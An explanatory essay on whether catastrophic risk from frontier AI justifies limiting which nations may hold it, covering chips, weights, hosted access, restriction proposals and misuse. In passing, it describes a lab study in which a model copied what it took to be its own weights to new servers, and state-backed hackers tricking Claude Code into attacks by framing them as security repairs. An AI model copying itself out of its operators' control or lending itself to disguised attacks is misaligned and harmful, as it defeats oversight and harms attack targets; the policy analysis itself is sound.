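# Does catastrophic risk from advanced AI justify restricting which nations may hold it?

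## What it means for a nation to hold powerful AI

The most capable AI systems are general tools. A single model can write software, explain laboratory biology and look for security flaws in computer networks, and people can use each of these abilities to do harm. Some researchers and officials think the possible harm is so great that the nations with the strongest systems should keep them from certain other nations, much as nuclear powers have tried to do with the bomb. Critics answer that such a rule would be unfair, would fail or would make conflict more likely. The dispute became practical in June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable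 5* (2026) dates the return of general access to 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

Both were frontier systems, meaning AI at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Whether it makes sense to keep a nation from having such systems depends on which harms this would prevent and what counts as having one.

### The harms

Misuse is deliberate use of AI by people to cause large-scale harm. For example, a small group with little laboratory training might follow a model's instructions to make and release a dangerous virus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also counts accidents by careless users as misuse.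 The narrower definition is more useful for discussing nations, because a government that suspects another's intentions wants different things from one that doubts the other's competence.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. For example, a system working on a long task might copy itself to rented servers abroad and keep running after its operators shut down the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model carried out a crude version of the first step, copying files it treated as its own code and weights to new servers when it had the chance. The report, whose evidence ends in December 2025, found that models could not yet do this reliably in the real world, where a cloud company would ask for proof of identity.

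Experts disagree on how bad an event must be to count as a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions from laws, company policies and research papers. Some require that nobody has a clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. The paper proposes three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can end it, perhaps with great sacrifice. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the standard case. If a system's operators could not stop it but a government could by cutting power to a region, the loss of control would be bounded.

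Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Someone might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential services across whole countries, such as a cyberattack that disables several nations' power grids for weeks. Societies have recovered from events of that size. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an example that need not involve any deaths, in which AI systems take power from nearly all humans, against everyone's intentions, and humans never regain it.

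*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophe from three unrecoverable outcomes (collapse of civilisation, disempowerment and extinction) so that an argument does not shift unnoticed from one to another. Such shifts are easy to make when debating which nations may hold AI. An advocate makes one by citing a nation's record of cyberattacks as proof that it must be barred from AI forever to prevent extinction.

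### Four things a nation can have

A nation is a holder if its government or firms can run a frontier system without another nation's permission. A transfer is any act that moves a nation toward that position by giving it chips, model weights, hosted access or know-how it lacked. These four differ considerably in who can later take them away.

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, which sit by the thousand in data centers. The chips and data centers together are usually called compute, and a finished model also needs compute every time somebody uses it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, because they are physical goods that a state can count, track and refuse to sell. A supplier nation can stop the next shipment, but it has no simple way to recover chips already running in a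 foreign building, short of persuasion, seizure or sabotage. The paper proposes that chips carry features that report their location, which would help a supplier find smuggled chips but would not by itself recover them. Even so, a nation cut off from supply falls behind over time, because newer chips outclass the ones it has.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who copies the files and has enough compute can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and these models are called open-weight models. Developers cannot undo publication. Sites that host the files can delete them, which stops casual users, but a determined person will have kept a copy or will find one elsewhere. That person can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer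 cannot fix copies it does not run. For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all nations share.

Theft has the same result without the developer's consent. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers. No one can revoke weights once they have crossed a border, whether by download or by theft.

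Hosted access means using a model that runs on someone else's computers. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on those computers. Either the company or the government with authority over it can cut a customer off. Of the four, only hosted access can be withdrawn cleanly from a distance by a supplier. This can happen quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the June order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the shutdown the same day.

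Even so, the customer keeps the model's answers. With enough of them, it can use distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, to produce new weights that it owns. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for American countermeasures, and "much" is imprecise. But whatever the exact share, a supplier that sells hosted access widely also slowly gives away some of the capabilities it tries to keep back by refusing to release weights.

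Know-how is what engineers and researchers have learned about building these systems, such as how to prepare the data and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. Barnett and Scher list the security of such "algorithmic secrets" separately from the security of weights, which makes sense because people carry know-how with them and securing a server can't contain it. Know-how can go out of date, but nobody can revoke it. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) points out that some of the people who created the Mythos models are foreign nationals. The June order cut off their access to the models, but they kept what they knew about making the next one.

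What a nation can do also depends on which of the four it has together. A nation with chips and weights can run a system today, while one with chips and know-how needs money and time to train its own weights first. Hosted access alone doesn't let a nation run a system itself or train one.

### Cases that strain the definition

A nation may have large data centers on its soil in which a foreign company runs its own closed model. The nation can stop the model whenever it likes by cutting the power or sending in the police, but it is not a holder, because it cannot make the model run if the company withdraws the weights or keeps them encrypted. It could become a holder within days by loading an open-weight model onto the same machines, or immediately and permanently by seizing the company's weights in usable form. Counting data centers therefore overstates the current number of holders, and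 it also understates how many nations could soon join them.

A nation that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own chips needs no one's permission. Whether it counts as a holder of powerful AI depends on how close that model is to the frontier, so it can stop being a holder without losing any ability if developers elsewhere release something much stronger. Distance to the frontier is the right measure for worries about military advantage. For worries about misuse, the measure should be whether the model has passed some fixed level of danger, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after a better one appears. The nation also depends on others for its next model unless it knows how to train one.

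An ally whose ministries, hospitals and banks all use an American model through hosted access may get more out of it than some holders do. But the ally is not a holder, because another government can end its access. Froman compares this American control with China's over magnets or Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. A contract or a treaty promise would make a cut-off less likely, but the other government could still impose one. If the supplier instead installed the weights on the ally's own secure servers under a licence, the ally would need permission in law but not in practice. Practice is the better test of holding, since a nation that breaks a licence in an emergency still has a working model.

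### Kinds of restriction

Proposals to limit who holds AI differ in whom they bind. Under an unequal restriction, some nations may hold frontier systems and others may not. Under a universal restriction, no nation may build or hold systems beyond a set limit. Under a conditional restriction, any nation may hold frontier systems if it meets stated terms, such as guarding weights to an agreed standard and admitting inspectors. Conditional rules may be a fair compromise, but if the present holders write the terms and only rich nations can afford to meet them, the result looks much like an unequal restriction.

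Barnett and Scher compare a worldwide halt to frontier AI development with a project in which the US government races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants frontier development to stop. They rate the American project as low risk for misuse, because few others would have the technology, but high risk for loss of control and war. They rate the halt as low risk for all three. These ratings are judgements, and other experts would rate the risks differently. Still, a rule that reduces one of these risks may leave another unchanged or make it worse.

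Restrictions also differ in who makes them. A supplier nation can act alone under its own law. In the United States, the June order was likely based on a 2018 export-control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The statute lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A nation acting alone can impose restrictions quickly and withdraw them just as quickly. In May 2025 the same department announced that it would rescind the previous administration's "AI diffusion" rule on exports.

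Suppliers can agree to refuse the same buyers, so that a nation turned away by one seller cannot simply buy from another. Only the sellers have to consent to this. A treaty is harder to get because the nations it restricts must also consent, but they can then accept inspections that no foreign supplier could impose on them. A treaty can set different rules for different nations, as the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) does, or the same rules for all, like the ban on superintelligence that the campaigner Andrea Miotti has proposed.

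### States and terrorist groups

Keeping AI from a state is a different task from keeping it from a terrorist group, although "nonproliferation" often refers to both. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this difference. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They would deny AI only to "rogue actors", arguing that all nations, including rivals, want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

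A large state that cannot buy a frontier system may be able to build one, so refusing to sell it one delays it for an uncertain length of time. A terrorist group has no data centers and cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so it needs hosted access, an open-weight model or stolen weights. Stopping it depends mostly on how well the nations that hold frontier systems screen customers, guard weights and control which models their firms publish, and these domestic measures don't require barring any nation from holding AI.

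The distinction between restricting states and restricting non-state groups is not perfectly sharp. Hendrycks and his co-authors count "small pariah states" among the rogue actors, so a counterterrorism policy that used their category would still restrict some nations and not others. A government can also defend keeping AI from a state as a way of keeping it from a group, if it believes the state would pass on model weights or guard them badly. That defence depends on the factual claim that this state would leak more than the existing holders do, and it supports making access conditional on security more than it supports permanent exclusion.

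### Who holds frontier systems in late 2026

American companies have the strongest systems. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American firms at the frontier with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. The Chinese models are some months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the gap at four months, citing a Mozilla report, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. Chinese firms also publish the best open-weight models, which the House Homeland Security Committee found already in wide use across the American economy. The United States therefore holds powerful AI, and so does China unless "near the frontier" means within a few weeks of it. Developers in France, Canada, South Korea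 and Switzerland have trained general-purpose language models, but none of these is among the leaders. Most other nations can use frontier systems only through hosted access. If they want a model that no foreign government can switch off, they can download an open-weight one, most likely Chinese, provided they have the chips to run it.

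## The argument for restriction, premise by premise

So few nations can run frontier systems that keeping the number of holders small is still conceivable. The argument that someone should do it has five premises:

1. Frontier systems carry a real chance of catastrophe.
2. That chance rises with the number of holders, or when certain kinds of nation become holders.
3. Restriction can keep the number down, or keep those nations out, for long enough to matter.
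4. The harms of restriction are smaller than the harm it prevents, and no milder measure does as well.
5. Someone is entitled to impose it.

The argument needs all five premises. If premise 1 is false, there is nothing to prevent. If premise 2 is false, one holder is as dangerous as ten, so excluding nations achieves nothing. If premise 3 is false, the excluded nations bear the burdens of restriction and the catastrophe still happens at about the same time. If premise 4 is false, restriction does more harm than good, or a less burdensome measure would have done the same good. If premise 5 is false, a restriction could make the world safer and still wrong the nations under it, much as the best driver in a town would wrong the neighbours by confiscating their car keys.

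Five premises that each look likely can be unlikely to all be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five a chance of about 33%. They are not fully independent (the bigger the danger in premise 1, the easier it is to satisfy premise 4), so the figure is only illustrative. Even if this argument fails, there are other arguments for restriction. A government may refuse to sell AI chips to a hostile state for the same reason it refuses to sell it fighter jets, but then it cannot claim to be acting for everyone's safety.

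"Catastrophe" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey gives premise 1 some support, though nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. It doesn't support premise 2, because the question did not specify which nations would hold the AI. The case for premise 2 often rests on terrorism, since AI held by more nations is plausibly more likely to leak. An advocate who uses extinction surveys to show how large the danger is, and terrorism to show that it grows with the number of holders, is combining incomplete arguments about two different catastrophes.

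### Three policies under one name

People who accept the argument want quite different policies. Some would allow frontier systems only to the safest holders, meaning those that guard weights well, screen customers and have no wish to do mass harm. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this, but would exclude only those they call "rogue actors". Their reasoning about great powers counts against a stricter standard. A state that races for dominance threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of its AI, so they have reason to sabotage the project.

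Another policy is to deny AI to rivals so that the leading nation has time to be cautious. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a month on safety tests and stay ahead, but one whose competitor is weeks behind may lose its lead. The best-known advocate of denying AI to rivals is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he described two possible outcomes. If China could get the millions of chips he thought necessary for AI smarter than almost all humans, both it and the United States would have such AI. If well-enforced export controls stopped China, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help build better AI. He said in a footnote that the aim was to deny authoritarian countries military dominance, and that everyone should share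 the benefits in science and medicine.

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would. The restriction would therefore be unequal at first but could become conditional. He also wants compulsory safety tests and wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Quartz described the regulation in another of his essays as a way to gain time without halting progress. But his stated reasons for wanting democracies to lead are military and political, and he does not say how much of that lead they should give up to go slower.

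The American lead may be small. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines of the Second World War. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy at Anthropic, put the lead at six to nine months in July 2026. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes about seven. Eighteen months before Chhabra's estimate, Amodei had judged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was matching American models seven to ten months older. These are rough comparisons of different models, but they give no sign that export controls widened the gap, though the controls may still have stopped it from closing.

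The remaining policy is to deny advanced AI to all nations. Scher and his co-authors, from the institute that produced Barnett and Scher's earlier study, drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that a halt must cover every country, because otherwise only the cautious would stop. If only the United States paused, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. The draft would forbid the same training to everyone but distribute power unequally. The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, and the coalition would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, more forceful disruption against states outside it.

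These policies conflict. Amodei wants to extend the American lead, while Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give it up. The policies also rest on different readings of premise 2. Restricting AI to the safest holders makes sense if the danger comes from careless or malicious holders. Denying AI to rivals makes sense if the danger comes from competition. A universal halt needs the stronger claim that AI is too dangerous for anyone to hold, including the leader. Evidence for one reading often does little to support the others. For example, proof that an open-weight model could help a terrorist make a virus would be a good reason to guard weights everywhere, but a weak reason to single out China, because its government does not want a pandemic either.

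Firms that urge controls on their competitors also stand to gain from them. Chhabra said the lead might have been a year to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled American models, and Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would hold back its competitors. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presented Amodei's case as a choice between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to want a second source for numbers such as Chhabra's estimate, though it does not make the company's claims false, and Amodei also asks for tests that could block his own company's products.

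### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known precursor of the argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

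That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve problems between them when their vital security is at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

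Two of Nick Bostrom's imaginary cases are relevant to restricting which nations may hold AI. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and eventually enough people do to cause a catastrophe. In "safe first strike", whichever great power attacks first survives almost unharmed, so even ordinary governments have a strong reason to attack. Restricting a technology to two rival powers would help with easy nukes but not with a safe first strike.

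Bostrom's own remedies also go beyond denying access. He thinks general protection would require extremely effective policing inside every state and strong governance over all of them. He thinks limiting access to materials works for some technologies but fails when the ingredients are everywhere. Reducing the number of dangerous people may also help less than one would expect. Because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5% or 10%. He allows that a superpower dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else could, in theory, provide the governance the hypothesis calls for. This is the closest he comes to endorsing an unequal restriction, and he does not judge whether such a world would be better overall.

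He also offers a starting point for premise 5. He argues that if one release of a virus could kill billions, other states would have grounds for complaint against a state that refused to adopt the necessary safeguards. The complaint is about the risk that state imposes on others, so it applies to careless holders and careless newcomers alike and gives no reason to exclude a careful newcomer.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look like luck. He argues that each technology grows out of others in steps that experts could map, so governments could spot dangerous lines of research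 before anyone completes them. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection, since he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which takes some foresight about which are which.

Ćirković's other objection weakens the case for restriction more. He argues that totalitarian rule makes many people want to destroy civilisation, so intense surveillance might enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel cannot show how common such people are. But if Ćirković is even partly right, a restriction that led to tyranny would also make misuse more likely, and nobody could estimate the two harms separately.

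### Weighing harms that cannot be undone

Expected-value reasoning multiplies how bad each outcome would be by its probability and adds up the results. It supports premise 4 because the stakes are so large. If extinction is a million times worse than the loss of an export market, then lowering its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth a hundred such markets. Precautionary reasoning omits this calculation and holds that when an outcome is irreversible and nobody knows its probability well, we should prevent it without waiting for proof. Scher and colleagues argue similarly when they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and other industries take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely.

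Both kinds of reasoning apply equally to disasters that restriction might cause. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could build an unshakable totalitarian regime, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

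Bostrom describes a case in which precaution supports opposite choices. Suppose Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They could have waited to avoid igniting the atmosphere, or tested the bomb to avoid a Nazi nuclear monopoly. A rule against irreversible risks can't settle the choice when every option carries one, so someone still has to estimate the probabilities.

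Barnett and Scher give rough ratings. They think an American project to control AI worldwide would lower the risk of misuse compared with today's lightly regulated development, but raise the risks of war and of "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate the risk of lock-in as medium even under a halt, the option they prefer. Ratings like these cannot be added together, so the example below uses numbers, which are illustrative and do not come from any study.

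| Outcome | Without restriction | With restriction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | 6% | 4% | −2 |
| Permanent tyranny | 1% | 2.5% | +1.5 |
| Great-power war | 0.5% | 1.5% | +1 |
| Total | 7.5% | 8% | +0.5 |

If the outcomes are equally bad and no two happen together, restriction adds 2.5 points of risk and removes 2, so it does slightly more harm than good. A half-point error in any of the three estimated changes would be enough to erase the difference. The tyranny estimate matters most because it is the larger of the two added harms. Restriction would reduce the total risk by a full point if it did not raise the risk of tyranny, but by only half a point if it did not raise the risk of war.

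Advocates and critics disagree about whether restriction makes tyranny more or less likely. Amodei thinks that AI could make autocratic repression permanent, so keeping it from autocracies should lower the risk. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring chips and researchers creates openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their reasoning supports a halt, under which nobody has superintelligence, but not a policy that lets only one nation or coalition have it.

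The result also depends on treating the three outcomes as equally bad, and humanity might recover from a great-power war. If such a war counts for half as much as the other two outcomes, the gains and harms in the table are equal. If it counts for less, restriction does more good than harm. The case for restriction is weaker if excluded nations catch up after nine months, because much of the 2-point gain may then disappear, while a war fought in the meantime cannot be undone.

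A restriction with a planned end might carry less risk of tyranny. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends that an AI limit last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely go ahead. Finke also expects that some actors might spend money to keep a limit in place after safe development has become possible. Under an unequal restriction, the nations and firms that still had frontier systems would have a motive to do so.

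Even a favourable result in the table would not settle premise 4, because a milder measure might reduce the total risk further. Suppose that security rules for all holders cut the risk of catastrophe only to 4.8% but left the risks of tyranny and war unchanged. The total would be 6.3%, compared with 6.5% under restriction, even if restriction added nothing to the risk of tyranny.

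## Misuse and the number of holders

Premise 2 holds only if one more state with a frontier system would make deliberate harm more likely. That state might use the system to do harm itself. It might also sell the weights, give them away, lose them to thieves, or collapse and lose track of them.

States already carry out many of the most serious cyberattacks. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that most of the nationally significant incidents his teams were handling came directly or indirectly from nation states, The Record reported. Some state hackers now use AI. In December 2026, US officials said that China-affiliated hackers were most likely behind recent intrusions at the CIA and the FBI (PYMNTS, *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives*, 2026). In an earlier case described by Just Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group used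 Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a handful of them. The hackers divided the work into small tasks and tricked the model into treating them as security repairs. They used an American model through hosted access, so they didn't need China to hold advanced AI of its own.

Spying is also very different from causing mass harm. A government that releases a contagious virus endangers its own people, and one that wrecks another country's power grid risks retaliation. The threat of retaliation is weaker if nobody can tell who attacked, and AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace.

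A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so will probably target the holder with the weakest security. A new holder therefore adds little risk of theft unless its security is worse than that of every existing holder, in which case it gives every thief an easier target. No holder is safe from every thief, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to secure weights against the most capable states, because this could take years and would drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They would settle for defences good enough to stop well-funded terrorist groups and insiders who want to publish weights on principle.

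A government that sells a model's weights keeps its own copy, unlike one that sells a warhead, and the buyer can sell more copies. Few governments would knowingly arm a terrorist group they couldn't control, so a sale to a friendly state is more likely. That state might then guard the weights badly or pass them on. Publishing the weights spreads them much further, since every state and group gets access at once. Chinese and American firms already publish models, so this danger exists even without new holders.

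When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left poorly secured enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and his co-authors credit an American programme, Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction, with helping to contain them. Containing model weights in a similar situation would be harder. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but if an unpaid engineer copied a model, the original would still be in place and nothing would be missing.

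### Adding up the risks

Suppose that each holder has the same chance, *p*, of causing or enabling a catastrophe over the next decade, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all *n* holders avoid catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, that chance is about 4% with two holders and about 18% with ten. These percentages, like those below, are illustrative.

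But holders are unlikely to be equally dangerous. The next example has eight careful holders at 0.5% each and two careless ones at 5% each.

| Who holds frontier systems | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All ten | 13.3% |
| Only the two careless holders | 9.8% |
| Only the eight careful holders | 3.9% |

Removing the eight careful holders out of ten lowers the risk by 3.5 points, while removing only the two careless ones lowers it by 9.4 points. The risk therefore depends more on who holds the systems than on how many do, and a rule that only minimised the number of holders could exclude the wrong nations.

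The last row slightly overstates the benefit of exclusion, because it assumes that an excluded nation poses no risk. If the two careless nations each still posed a 2% risk through older open-weight models, the total would be 7.7%. If they instead improved their security and customer checks until they were as safe as the others, all ten could keep their systems at a total risk of 4.9%. But careless governments might not agree to improve, and some might also be malicious.

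The risks are also unlikely to be independent. All ten holders might protect their weights with the same software, so one flaw would expose them all. If ten risks of 2% were perfectly correlated, the holders would all fail together or not at all, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 2% instead of 18%. If about half of each holder's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total would be about 10.5%. Correlation therefore weakens the case for reducing the number of holders, but it makes simultaneous disasters more likely, and countries hit at the same time can't help each other, for example by sending engineers to restore power.

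Holders can also affect one another's risk. A government that fears falling behind may spend less on security, in which case *p* rises with *n* and the formula gives too low a total. But a new holder might find and report flaws in software that everyone uses, which would lower the risk for the others.

### When a holder means well

A nation with good intentions can still misjudge what is safe to release. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group.

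Publishing the weights of a powerful model is a step of this kind. Suppose publishing a model would do more harm than good, and each of ten holders has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less. The holder that publishes is likewise the one with the most favourable view of the consequences.

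The curse arises only if each holder can act alone, their errors are at least partly independent, and each follows its own estimate without allowing for what the others think. If all ten have the same blind spot, ten are hardly more likely to publish than one. A holder can also reason that if nine others have studied the same question and held back, it has probably missed something. Bostrom and colleagues defend a "principle of conformity" along these lines. The holders could also avoid the curse by agreeing not to publish dangerous models without the others' consent, which would not require anyone to give up a frontier system.

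If such an agreement requires every holder's consent, a single mistaken holder can block something useful. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general. That may be right about most inventions, but most inventors can withdraw a product that turns out badly. Publishing weights is permanent, so even a policy that usually did good could be a mistake if it occasionally released something catastrophic.

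### Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about people whom threats cannot reliably deter. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of mutual sabotage might restrain great powers, but that terrorists are too unpredictable for it to work on them, so governments must limit what terrorists can do. Their plan has overlapping layers because they assume each will sometimes fail.

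Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there, with tamper-evident cameras recording between visits, and would verify the disposal of chips that owners declared obsolete. A chip's position can also be estimated to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals between it and known locations. That is enough to tell which country it is in, and the chip could be designed to shut down in a country where it was not allowed. Manufacturers could also make chips that stop working without regular authorisation, or that connect only to approved chips, so that a smuggler could not easily build a large cluster.

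Information security protects model weights and research ideas. Companies would give employees access only to what their jobs require, watch for insiders who might leak, and vet new staff with the government's help. Nations would also agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

The remaining layer is safeguards on the models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, they filter users' prompts and the models' answers, and they add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass such measures before one succeeded. They also propose that companies check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help with pathogens that an anonymous user could not. These safeguards work when users reach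 the model through a company's servers, but someone who has the weights can remove them.

Most of this argument doesn't carry over to states. A terrorist group may want mass death and has no territory to lose, while a government usually has to consider its population and its own survival. Denying AI to a country also affects its hospitals and businesses, whereas denying it to a terrorist group does the public no harm. The plan also needs states to cooperate, because inspectors can enter a foreign data center only if the host government lets them in, and a government that may not own the best chips has less reason to help count everyone else's. The paper itself argues that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

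The argument does apply to a state that behaves like a criminal group or would supply AI to one. North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking, is an obvious candidate, and it would fit the paper's category of small pariah states. But this reason for exclusion depends on what a particular government has done or seems likely to do, so it gives no reason to keep frontier systems from Brazil.

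### Biological misuse

Hendrycks and his co-authors use the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to show that some groups want to kill at random. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with AI could do far worse, because a model could give it step-by-step guidance on designing a pathogen, obtaining the materials and spreading it. They also report that by early 2025 some leading systems without biological safeguards already outperformed experts on many virology benchmarks.

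A benchmark is a set of test questions, so a high score is good evidence that a model knows virology. It is weaker evidence that a novice could use the model to make a virus, which involves keeping cells alive, noticing contamination and working out why a step failed. Researchers could learn more by giving some novices a model and others only ordinary internet search, then counting how many in each group complete real laboratory tasks. Some doubt would remain, because the experiment has to use harmless organisms and a terrorist would also have to buy supplies without attracting attention. The developers' decision to add safeguards in 2025 was sensible, but it doesn't show how much the models help.

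If a model can guide a novice through every step of a biological attack, the number of states that hold it matters less than whether any of them lets the weights leak. One leak would be enough, since a virus copies itself and a small release of it can become a pandemic. The paper describes biology as a field where AI helps attackers more than defenders, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than an attack takes to spread.

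### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The evidence about cyberattacks is more direct. In November 2026, NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors had suffered outages or lost control of their systems. The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that split a human's goal into steps and have an AI model carry them out with hacking tools. Developers designed these programs to test an organisation's defences with its permission.

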